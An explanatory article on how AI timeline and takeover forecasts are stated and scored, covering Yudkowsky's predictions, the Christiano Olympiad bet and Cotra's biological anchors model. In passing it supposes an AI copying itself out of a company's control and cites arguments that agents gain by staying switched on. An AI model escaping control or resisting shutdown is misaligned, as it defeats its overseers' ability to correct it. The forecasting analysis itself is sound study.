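# Forecasts of AI timelines and AI catastrophe: how they have held up, and how realistic the models behind them are

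## How AI forecasts are stated and scored

Researchers have predicted the progress of artificial intelligence since the field began in the 1950s. Some forecasts today are about when AI will be able to do, for example, the whole job of a software engineer or a scientist. Others are about how likely very capable systems are to bring about an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over the future against human wishes. Forecasters' dates differ by decades, and their probabilities of takeover range from below 1% to above 90%.

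Some of the forecast dates have now passed, so those forecasts can be compared with what happened if they were definite enough. Even then, a person who gave 10% to an event that happened may have judged its probability better than a person who gave it 90%.

### Dates, conditions, risks and stories

A timeline forecast is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a defined level of capability. Forecasters usually publish one number, the median, which is the date by which they think arrival is as likely as not. Some instead publish the mode, the single most likely year. The two can be years apart because the distribution has a long tail on one side, since a technology cannot arrive before today but can arrive very late or never. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone an 8% chance of arriving in 2027, 14% in 2028, 11% in 2029, 8% in 2030, 6% in 2031 and 4% in 2032, and spreads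 the remaining 49% over later decades and "never". The mode is 2028, but the median is 2032, when the running total first passes 50%. If the milestone has not arrived by the end of 2028, that would do little to refute the forecast, which gave that outcome a 78% chance.

Many timeline forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down through regulation, a treaty or a pause among the companies. A forecaster might give a milestone a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and think a slowdown is 30% likely. The overall probability is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%. Quoting the 60% as an unconditional forecast overstates the forecaster's overall probability, and if a slowdown does happen, the 60% cannot be scored because its condition was not met.

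People quote probabilities of catastrophe even more loosely. "Ten percent" may mean by 2100 or at any time. It may refer to human extinction or to loss of control, and it may be conditional on someone building superhuman AI. A forecaster who sees a 50% chance of superhuman AI being built, and a 10% chance of AI takeover if it is, has an overall takeover probability of 5%, leaving aside takeover by lesser systems.

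A scenario describes one possible course of events. *AI 2027*, a detailed narrative that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, is an example. Forecasters may think the path they describe is more likely than any other single path and still expect events to depart from it. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance of happening, given that the earlier ones happened, there is an 11% chance that all ten happen. Checking a scenario event by event is therefore a poor test of the forecasters unless they also published the probabilities behind it.

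### Resolution, calibration and scores

Resolution means judging, by criteria fixed in advance, whether a predicted event happened. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, looked at long-range forecasts from past decades and found many that can't be resolved. A 1964 forecast was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, with no figure for reliability. A 1983 forecast was that large corporate farms with absentee owners would not make up "a significant number of farms" by 2000. Forecasts of machine intelligence have the same problem, because it may be unclear whether a machine that beats people at chess would count as intelligent.

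The usual standard for a forecasting question is the clairvoyance test, which a question passes if a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it meant. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) describes the test this way. On nuclear proliferation, the team asked whether a country would officially declare that it had nuclear weapons, backed by at least one verifiable test explosion. The wording still drew complaints, and the team rescored some outcomes to see how much the complaints mattered.

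Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in five of the events they give a 20% chance will happen. Calibration is a property of a series of forecasts, not of any single one.

Scores are calculated for each question. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over questions. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better for both. Suppose forecaster A gives an event 10%, forecaster B gives it 40%, and it happens. A's Brier score is (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and B's is (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. A's log score is −ln 0.1 = 2.30 and B's is −ln 0.4 = 0.92.

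| | Brier, event happens | Brier, event does not happen | Log, event happens | Log, event does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10%) | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| B (40%) | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.51 |

B did better here, but one question shows very little about who is the better forecaster. If A gives 10% and B gives 40% on each of ten unrelated questions, A has the better average Brier score when two or fewer of the events happen, and otherwise B does.

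Both scores are "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes *q* and reports *p* has an expected Brier score of *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The two scores treat confident errors differently. If one person gives an event a 1% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens, their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are 4.61 and 6.91. Someone who gave it zero has an infinite log score. Much of the argument over AI forecasts concerns events to which somebody gave a few per cent or less, so the choice of score can change which forecaster scores better.

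Good calibration alone can be worthless. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, imagines a betting market, in a sport without draws, that puts every team at 50%. It is perfectly calibrated and completely uninformative. A market that named a certain winner for each game and missed 1% of them would be slightly worse calibrated and far more useful. The Brier score captures the difference because it splits into calibration error, minus discrimination, plus uncertainty. To compute these, one groups the forecasts by stated probability:

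- Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the frequency of events in that group.
- Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency.
- Uncertainty is the overall frequency multiplied by one minus itself, and depends only on the questions.

For the market at 50%, the sum is 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. For the market of certain winners it is 0.0001 − 0.2401 + 0.25 = 0.01. (Its log score, on the other hand, would be infinite, since it gave no chance at all to results that occurred.)

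A score also needs a baseline for comparison. If a certain kind of event happens 2% of the time, anyone who always answers 2% will get a Brier score of about 0.02, which looks very good but takes no skill. Two common baselines are "no change", which assumes that things stay as they are, and trend extrapolation, which continues the recent trend. Both can be hard to beat. Dudley and Magdaleno (2026) report that prediction markets did worse than simple baselines at forecasting infectious disease (*Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*). On 38 resolved questions from a 2022 tournament on existential risk, individual forecasters beat neither "no change" nor trend extrapolation, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. In AI, "no change" is easy to beat because most measures have been climbing fast,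 so correct forecasts of steep progress should also have to beat trend extrapolation.

*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* estimates that it takes around 100 separate questions to tell a forecaster's skill from luck. The essay is by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, the research programme that first identified superforecasters. These are people selected for unusually accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. People who forecast AI seldom have a record that long, and their questions are seldom separate. Scores on a mathematics benchmark, scores on a coding benchmark and the revenue of AI companies all rise faster if computing power and algorithms improve faster, so someone who wrongly expected slow progress will be wrong about all three.

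By a standard statistical formula, *n* questions whose errors correlate with each other at *ρ* carry about as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent questions. At a correlation of 0.5, twenty questions are worth 1.9 independent ones, and adding more questions never raises the figure above 2. Someone who correctly forecast results on ten AI benchmarks between 2022 and 2026 has mostly shown that they were right about the pace of progress in those years, which is useful evidence but amounts to little more than one correct prediction.

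### Why takeover forecasts resist scoring

Even a takeover forecast with a clear definition and a date would be scored only if no takeover happened, because nobody would be scoring forecasts after one. The lowest probability would therefore always score best. This means the Brier and log scores are no longer proper, because a forecaster who cared only about their record would report zero, whatever they believed.

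Survival up to now is evidence of a sort, though very weak. Tetlock and colleagues give the formula for risk that accumulates at a constant rate: if the chance of an event in each year is *f*, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one such event in *T* years is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. A 1% yearly risk of nuclear war makes 63.4% over a century. (People who simply add the yearly risks arrive at 100%, and people who average them arrive at 1%.)

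The same formula can be reversed to turn a long-range probability into a yearly one. Over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100, at a constant yearly hazard, a 50% probability of takeover implies a risk of about 0.89% a year, and a 10% probability implies about 0.14%. The higher estimate gives a 0.5^(4/78), or 96.5%, chance of four years without a takeover, and the lower gives a 0.9^(4/78), or 99.5%, chance. No takeover happened in the four years after 2022. The likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the evidence favours one estimate over the other, is therefore 99.5 / 96.5, or about 1.03. An observer who found the two estimates equally credible in 2022 should now give the lower one a probability of 50.8% and the higher one 49.2%. Reaching 2100 without a takeover would raise the ratio only to 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8.

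A constant hazard is a simplification. Most people who fear takeover tie the danger to systems much more capable than those of 2022, so they would put less of the risk in the first four years, and surviving those years is even weaker evidence against their view. It is stronger evidence against anyone who expected the danger early. A forecaster who gave takeover a 25% chance by the end of 2026 gave only a 75% chance to the actual outcome, so the ratio against the 10% forecaster is 1.33, which is modest but no longer negligible.

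### Substitutes for an answer

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, attribute the difficulty to "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". The obvious response is to look for intermediate milestones that resolve soon and bear on the distant outcome. A milestone helps only to the extent that the two sides disagree about it. Suppose people who are worried about takeover give a 40% chance that, by 2028, an AI system will copy itself out of a company's control and stay at large for a month, and sceptics give 10%. If this happens, it favours the worried side by 4 to 1, whereas four safe years favoured the lower estimate by only about 1.03 to 1. If both sides give it 40%, an onlooker learns nothing from the outcome about which side to believe on takeover. Milestones on which the two sides disagree are hard to find, because many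 worried people expect things to look normal until quite late.

Another approach is to ask conditional questions, such as how likely takeover is if governments pause AI development and how likely it is if they do not. The answers do not show what a policy would achieve. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains why, using mask mandates in the COVID-19 pandemic as an example. Governments are most likely to order masks when deaths are high, so a forecaster may predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, even if convinced that masks save lives.

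The same thing can happen with a pause in AI development. Suppose the world is equally likely to be dangerous or mild. In the dangerous world, governments pause with 80% probability, and a pause cuts the chance of takeover from 30% to 20%. In the mild world, they pause with 20% probability, and a pause cuts the chance from 2% to 1%. The probability of takeover is then 16.2% given a pause and 7.6% given no pause. The pause appears to double the risk, even though by assumption it lowers the risk in both worlds.

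One remedy is to ask forecasters to imagine that the policy takes effect immediately and everything else stays the same, but then no event will ever resolve the question. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) describes how the Forecasting Research Institute is studying the gap with Freeciv, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change only one thing and see what happens. This lets them measure how well AI forecasters handle ordinary, conditional and causal questions. Alexander reports that AI systems now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but that they did significantly worse on conditional ones when the institute tested them about a year earlier.

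Reciprocal scoring does not use the outcome. Organisers recruit forecasters with strong track records, split them into two independent teams, and pay each person according to how close their answer is to the other team's median. Karger, Monrad and colleagues propose a prize inversely proportional to the squared distance. The reasoning is that if forecasters expect the other team to work hard and aim at the truth, their best guess about that team's answer is their own best guess about the truth.

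In their first experiment, the team randomly assigned people to different incentives on questions that did resolve. People under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those under a proper scoring rule, and both groups were more accurate than a control group with neither incentive. In the second experiment, panels of superforecasters estimated how 13 US government policies would affect COVID-19 deaths, and the panels converged on a ranking that the team thinks holds up in hindsight. The 2022 tournament on existential risk later used reciprocal scoring.

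The method's inventors acknowledge that the payment does not by itself make the answer true. They imagine three forecasters who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and who win a prize only if they agree. All three may say zero without doing any research, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, no forecaster gains by changing their answer alone. But if everyone knows that at least one of the three always does the serious modelling, only the 500 million answer is stable. The inventors also consider facts that one team might miss. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or 0.5%.

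Errors that skilled forecasters share are a more serious problem. If both teams underestimate AI, each member earns the most by matching the underestimate, and their agreement can't be distinguished from accuracy. The paper argues that forecasters with proven records are unlikely to be biased, and the first experiment partly supports this. But those records come from questions that resolved within a few years, and it is unclear whether they predict accuracy on forecasts that run to the end of the century.

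### How accurate collective forecasts have been

There is good evidence that pooled forecasts are well calibrated on short and medium horizons. *The knowability of the future* (Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues, 2026; later published in the journal PNAS) examined about a million resolved forecasts from Polymarket, Kalshi and Manifold, where people trade contracts on future events, and from Metaculus, a forecasting platform. Events with a forecast of *p*% happened about *p*% of the time, across twelve domains and at horizons from hours to years.

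NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), a Russian-language report on the study, gives the exact count as 1,014,122. It also reports that forecasts were already calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life, when most of the information had yet to come in. Accuracy rose later mainly because participants got better at telling the events that would happen from those that would not (discrimination, in the sense above). The platforms consistently gave too much probability to events in military conflict, international relations and technology, and too little to events connected with elections.

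Tabarrok (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, found the result unsurprising and hard to improve on. Decker found the attention it received annoying, for the reason the 50% sports market illustrates, and instead compared the Brier scores of markets with those of other forecasts. Markets also did well on this stricter measure, consistently beating all the others except sports betting odds, which are themselves market prices. This good record covers horizons of a few years at most.

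There is much less evidence on longer horizons. Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts that experts and well-informed generalists had made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years, the last of which could not be scored until 2022. Accuracy fell as the horizon lengthened, and it fell faster on topics where expertise had given no advantage at short range. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not which borders would change. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge several defects in the study: small samples, a crude definition of expertise, a flawed probability scale and little time for the forecasters to think. They also deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, whereas AI changes quickly.

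AI may also be an exception to the good record at short range. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous open questions in mathematics, within the year, and AI then solved one. On technology questions as a whole, by contrast, the platforms' probabilities were generally too high, so an average over all of technology is a poor guide to AI.

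Some arguments about takeover start from an idealised model rather than from trends or pooled judgement. Such a model describes a perfect reasoner or decision-maker mathematically, ignoring limits of computation and how engineers built the system. A theorist might prove that, under certain assumptions, agents with very different goals all do better by staying switched on, and a reader might then raise their probability of takeover. But the theorem includes no date and no probability for any event, so it can't be given a Brier score or a log score. Readers can only check the proof and judge how closely a trained neural network meets its assumptions.

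## Eliezer Yudkowsky's predictions and the dispute over deferring to him

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and AI researcher who has warned for more than twenty years that an AI far more capable than humans would probably kill everyone, unless someone first works out how to give it safe goals. He and the philosopher Nick Bostrom did more than anyone else to develop and spread this concern. In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In a 2022 essay known as "Death with Dignity", he treated human extinction from AI as close to certain.

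Most of Yudkowsky's readers can't check his arguments in detail, and a forecast of extinction can't be usefully scored, so someone choosing a career or awarding a grant may ask how good his earlier predictions were. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel argued that they were mixed at best and that nobody should give Yudkowsky's estimates special weight. His post started a dispute that was still going on in 2025.

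### Nanotechnology and the first dates for AI

Yudkowsky's first forecasts of extinction were about nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things atom by atom. In *Re: Major Technologies*, a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that "Nanotech's first applications will be entirely destructive". He thought the most likely ends were "grey goo", meaning self-copying machines that consume the Earth, and a nuclear war provoked by the threat of nanotechnology. In an essay from the same year, which Garfinkel quotes, he guessed that the technology would arrive "no later than 2010" and wrote of "the virtual certainty of deliberate misuse". *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives his forecast as a 70% or higher chance of extinction, with the catastrophe coming between 2003 and 2015. The 70% may instead have been his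 probability that someone would build the technology.

Nobody has built such machines, so the 2015 date was wrong. His claim about what would happen once they existed remains untested.

Yudkowsky's fear of nanotechnology was also why he wanted to build AI quickly. *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set 2010 as the target for creating a smarter-than-human AI, which he hoped would arrive in time to prevent a nanotechnological war. He called 2010 a deadline and wrote that it was "not the most likely date", so the target should not count as a failed forecast.

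In 2001 Yudkowsky expected his team's AI to "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". In *Re: Posthuman Politics*, a message from October of that year, Yudkowsky (2001) described his estimate for the Singularity, the arrival of smarter-than-human intelligence, as a curve that peaked at 2008–2010 and fell "to below 5% at 2005 and 2020". This assumed that world events went on more or less as usual and that the Singularity Institute existed. Three months later, in *Re: When Singularity?*, Yudkowsky (2002) gave a range of 2005 to 2020, with 2008 to 2015 more likely.

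Both conditions held, and 2020 passed without a Singularity. If "below 5%" was the total probability he left for all dates after 2020, his log score is at least 3.0 and his Brier score at least 0.90, both very poor. If it was the probability for 2020 alone, he could have left 20% or more for later years, and a 20% forecast would have a log score of 1.6.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, defended the 2001 forecast in a comment on Garfinkel's post. He pointed out that Yudkowsky had called it "only a guess", and thought the range sounded like a 70% confidence interval rather than a 90% one. The October message counts against this defence, at least on the first reading, because a probability of less than 5% at each end leaves more than 90% within the range.

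### Neural networks and the small team

Yudkowsky was also wrong about how people would build AI. In *The Plan to Singularity* he denied that a mind was a matter of "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". He thought the best existing AI was Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that revised its own hand-written rules. In 2001 the Singularity Institute was designing a programming language called Flare, which was supposed to solve problems that no other language realistically could. Garfinkel finds little sign that any of this work was useful to later AI. Today's leading systems are neural networks that get their abilities from a fairly simple training procedure run on huge amounts of data and hardware, which is close to the approach Yudkowsky rejected.

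He has since changed his mind, at least in part. In a 2021 discussion, he credited Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, with boldly and correctly predicting that making networks bigger would be enough to produce the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that GPT-4 was a bit smarter than he had thought this technology would get.

Parts of Yudkowsky's 1999 plan look better now than they did for many years. He argued that source code was the natural domain of AI, and that an AI industry should start with tools that make software cheaper to write. Coding assistants became one of the first large commercial uses of language models. He also thought that a mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding, and that building one quickly would take an industry. That was closer to what happened than the view in a note he added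 after July 2000, that a private research team might manage it with fewer resources.

### The 2008 debate with Robin Hanson

The small team was central to Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, which MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is slang for an AI suddenly improving itself far beyond human level.) Yudkowsky's typical scenario was "a brain in a box in a basement", in which an ordinary-sized team adds a few deep insights to the published research and writes an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. The AI then improves itself so quickly that nobody else can catch up. Hanson thought Yudkowsky underrated computing power and "content", roughly what people now call data.

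Hanson brought up economic output growing by twenty orders of magnitude, a factor of 10²⁰, in a week. Yudkowsky answered that this sounded right only for the last stage, after the AI had nanotechnology. He suggested some years of work to reach a critical point, then an improvement of two to six orders of magnitude, then nanotechnology and further growth. Garfinkel considers this a very extreme prediction even with half as many orders of magnitude and some delay.

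Garfinkel found four main reasons for it in the debate, and thinks they are weak:

- A person's genome fits in less than a gigabyte.
- The brain does not look very complicated next to, for example, a computer's operating system.
- Humans achieve far more than chimpanzees, which Yudkowsky put down to a small improvement in brain architecture.
- Natural selection is a simple process, and it produced the human mind.

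Garfinkel replies to the genome argument that a short program might be enough to specify a system as able as a human, while computing power still determines when anyone can train it. The argument from natural selection has a similar weakness. Natural selection is a simple process, but it ran for billions of years on enormous numbers of organisms, so it could equally suggest that simple methods need a great deal of computation.

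Developments since 2008 have supported Hanson's views on computing power and data, which have been central to progress in AI. But he also praised Cyc, another of Lenat's projects, in which people entered common-sense knowledge by hand, and Garfinkel calls it a clear dead end. Yudkowsky maintains that he came out of the debate better than Hanson, and that people who, like Hanson, expected gradual progress were surprised by AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. Habryka first wrote that Paul Christiano, another well-known alignment researcher, thought Hanson's predictions looked particularly bad. He then corrected himself, writing that Christiano thinks Hanson did better on sudden jumps and on competition between projects.

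The sudden jump in output that Yudkowsky predicted has not happened, but he gave no date for it, so the main question is still open. To make progress, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that each side write down how much improvement it expects from further investment in intelligence, and which historical observations would prove its assumptions wrong. This would have made the debate much easier to score.

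Yudkowsky's broadest and most successful prediction was that advanced AI would be enormously important, and dangerous enough to need serious research. He argued this when very few people took the idea seriously. He also rejected the 2050s median of the biological anchors model as too late. (Whether he wrongly predicted that AI would fail to grasp human values is a separate dispute.) But his being right that the danger deserves attention does not show that it has a 99% chance of killing everyone.

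### Garfinkel's argument and the replies

Garfinkel's first premise is that Yudkowsky's record is at best fairly mixed. He counts the nanotechnology and 2001 AI forecasts as clear failures. His more disputable examples are the Hanson debate and two cases in which he thinks Yudkowsky overrated arguments for AI risk.

Habryka objected that Garfinkel had chosen the examples because they reflected badly on Yudkowsky, and said he could write a more damaging post about any other leading figure in effective altruism, the movement where the dispute took place. Garfinkel had himself called the examples "cherry-picked" and written that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. Garfinkel later explained that he had read old papers and mailing lists, formed the impression that a dramatic and overconfident belief had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career, and written down the cases that came to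 mind first.

This only slightly weakens the first premise, since a record with both notable successes and clear failures is mixed however one finds the failures. It does more to weaken the second premise, that Yudkowsky *tends* to hold dramatic views too confidently, because a list of failures can't show how often he does so without a count of the successes.

The other objection to the examples is that some date from Yudkowsky's youth. He was about 20 when he finished the nanotechnology essay and 22 when he gave his probability curve for the Singularity. Habryka compared using the essay to digging up someone's high-school homework, and noted that Yudkowsky had repeatedly disowned his views from before 2002. Garfinkel rejects the comparison because very few people of that age decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, then found an organisation and spend years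 on it. He also argues that the old prediction closely resembles the current one.

Garfinkel is right that the early forecasts are relevant, but the objection weakens his case. Without them, he is left with examples that he himself called disputable. After the discussion, he conceded that he might drop one of these, about Yudkowsky's use of coherence theorems. Some reliance on old forecasts is unavoidable, because long-range predictions take decades to resolve, so the clearest failures will usually be old.

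Garfinkel also argued that Yudkowsky had not visibly learned from these mistakes. Yudkowsky had written about his early errors, but mostly about why he took so long to see the danger of AI. In reply, a commenter cited a passage that he read as a straightforward admission that the young Yudkowsky had not known about cognitive biases or the value of putting probability distributions on things. But in the October 2001 message, Yudkowsky gave a rough probability distribution and called himself "quantitative and probabilistic", so a failure to think in probabilities was not what went wrong with that forecast.

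Garfinkel concluded from these premises that people should defer to Yudkowsky no more than to anyone else who is smart and has spent a lot of time on AI risk. Garfinkel's own estimate of existential risk from misaligned AI this century was a low-to-mid single-digit percentage.

The alignment researcher Richard Ngo called this conclusion "transparently false" in the comments. He argued that seeing an important question before others do is itself a success, and that anyone who breaks new ground will get some things wrong, whereas critics won't find large errors in the record of someone who makes no large claims. He also took the effective altruism movement's large shift towards Yudkowsky's views as strong evidence in Yudkowsky's favour.

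Garfinkel replied that the first person to take a theory seriously is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. That person may be attached to the theory, or may have reached it early by being too confident. Yudkowsky also helped persuade many members of the movement, so their agreement is not independent evidence that he is right.

Ngo agrees that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but he proposes correcting for that and still giving Yudkowsky's worldview a lot of weight. In his example, an organisation's value depends on whether Yudkowsky's main claims are true, which Yudkowsky thinks is 90% likely and Ngo thinks is 10% likely. Ngo halves Yudkowsky's estimate to 45%, then gives it 30% of the weight and his own estimate 70%. The result is 20.5% (0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10%). This makes the organisation look about twice as valuable as it does on Ngo's view alone, a difference he thinks rarely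 changes a decision about a grant.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, disagreed. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at 99.99%. At that figure, preventing an extinction-level pandemic matters in only one possible future in 10,000, because AI kills everyone in the rest. At 50%, it matters in half of possible futures, so the same work is worth 5,000 times as much. Ngo's method would remove most of this gap, but only because it starts by halving Yudkowsky's confidence. How much to reduce his confidence depends on how well calibrated he is, which is the question Garfinkel raised.

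Garfinkel later conceded that his main conclusion was "importantly under-supported", because he had never explained how to weigh Yudkowsky's long experience against his errors. Yudkowsky's record is a good reason to discount his near-certainty, but not to ignore his arguments. It also does not show what probability should replace that near-certainty.

The dispute resumed in 2025, when Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, in *The problem of graceful deference*, called Yudkowsky the best strategic thinker on extinction risk from AI but thought that deferring to him had been a mistake. He argued that many people had followed Yudkowsky into technical research and too few had tried to convince the world not to build AI that could cause extinction. Benson-Tilsen wants people to say openly when they believe something mainly because Yudkowsky does, so that others don't mistake their agreement for independent judgment.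 Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these discussions, doubted that Yudkowsky was so good at strategy. He thought Yudkowsky had been wrong to believe that a small team could win a race to build AI while also making it safe, and that his confident style had encouraged too much deference.

### The Olympiad bet with Paul Christiano

Garfinkel looked for errors after the fact. Yudkowsky's bet with Christiano is better evidence in one respect, because both men gave their probabilities in advance. Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI systems on human feedback, expects AI to transform the world through fast but fairly continuous growth. Yudkowsky expects life to look normal until shortly before the end. In November 2021 they looked for something on which these views would lead to different predictions, and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. In this contest, school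 students have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems worth seven points each.

Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, recorded a bet on whether an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad would earn a gold medal under the contest's time limits in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano put the probability at 8%. Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more, and when he did not revise this, Christiano treated it as exactly 16%. They staked reputation rather than money.

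Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years. Yudkowsky gave no probability for this. Christiano counted problem 6 as the hardest, but would use problem 3 instead if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra.

Before the 2025 contest, Christiano added details about the terms on the page of a related betting market, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. Only complete solutions would count. The company had to choose its system before seeing the problems, and could not make a hundred attempts and report the best one. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible. He also noted that Yudkowsky had once used a looser condition, that the capability exist "by the end of 2025". The result made this difference unimportant.

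In 2024, systems from Google DeepMind had reached the silver-medal standard. On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced a gold-level result from an experimental language model. The model had worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, according to the announcement quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*. Google DeepMind announced its own gold two days later. Both systems scored 35 out of 42, solving problems 1 to 5 and missing problem 6 (Willison 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). Only Google had officially entered and had its result certified, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025). Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won.

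| Forecast of an AI gold by 2025 | Probability | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 | 2.53 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 | 1.83 |
| Betting market, soon after it opened in 2022 | 40% | 0.36 | 0.92 |

Yudkowsky's forecast was better than Christiano's, but neither was good. One trader reported pushing the market's estimate down from 58% to 40%. Traders later became too pessimistic as well. Mowshowitz (2025) writes in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* that prediction markets had put low odds on a gold that year.

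The missed problem, problem 6, was the hardest under Christiano's rule, so his 4% forecast did well. It was a combinatorics problem, and he had specifically said that language models were very unlikely to solve hard combinatorics problems. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that five solved problems were just enough for gold, and that AI systems could already solve problems of similar difficulty. The sixth was one of only three "brutal" problems since 2000. A mistake on any of the other five would have lost the gold and reversed the result of the bet, though the AI would have been almost as capable.

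Yudkowsky gave the gold a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so the likelihood ratio is 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. An observer who had thought the two men equally likely to be the better guide to AI should now favour Yudkowsky by 67% to 33%. Without a gold, the ratio would have been 0.92 / 0.84, or about 1.1, in Christiano's favour, and the observer should have favoured him by only 52% to 48%.

The 67% figure is an upper limit because it assumes that each man's number came from his whole view of AI. Neither had spent long on the question, and Christiano's first reaction, before he looked at past problems, was that a gold by 2025 was out of reach. Suppose there is a 25% chance that the numbers reflect a real difference in understanding, and that otherwise the gold had a 12% chance whichever man is the better guide. The probability of a gold is then 0.25 × 16% + 0.75 × 12%, or 13%, if Yudkowsky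 is the better guide, and 11% if Christiano is. The ratio falls to 1.18, and the observer's probability that Yudkowsky is the better guide rises from 50% to only 54%. One commenter suggested a ratio of about 1.05, which gives 51%. Christiano agreed that doubling Yudkowsky's weight would be unreasonable as a general rule.

The bet mainly tested how fast AI would progress in one field. Christiano had said in advance that an AI gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he expected to learn little from it about whether progress is continuous in areas that attract heavy investment, because few people had been working on automated proof. The bet did not test predictions of AI takeover, because a system can solve olympiad problems whether or not anyone can control its successors, and neither man's probability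 of a gold depended on such control.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also looked for bets closer to their real disagreement. Yudkowsky named several things that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, including the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends, and someone spending $10 trillion on training a single AI model. Christiano was willing to bet on fast economic growth. But Yudkowsky could win only once the end of the world looked too close to allow four more years of growth, and Christiano found it unsatisfying that he would have to pay just before the world ended.

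## The biological anchors model and its 2050s median

The 2050s median that Yudkowsky rejected as too late comes from Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. The foundation asked her to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. In September 2020 she posted her 200-plus-page *Draft report on AI timelines*. Readers call it "biological anchors" or "Bio Anchors" because she estimated the computation that advanced AI would need from the computation that brains and evolution have used. Cotra warned that many inputs were still in flux and asked people not to spread the main graphs on social media.

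Cotra forecast the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. More precisely, it would raise the growth of the world economy from 2–3% a year to 20–30% if people used it wherever it was profitable. This is a higher bar than many definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the term that most later reviewers use. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, projected how much computation an AI project could afford in each later year, and combined the two into a probability for each date.

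### How much computation training would take

The unit of computation is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ of them to train. Nobody knew how many a transformative model would take. Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. Epoch AI, in a 2022 guide to her model, gives six answers with her weights:

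| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: one brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (1 second to 17 minutes) | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (17 minutes to 12 days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (12 days to 32 years) | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution: all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
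| More than any of these | – | 10% |

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor computed about as much as a nematode worm and that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time.

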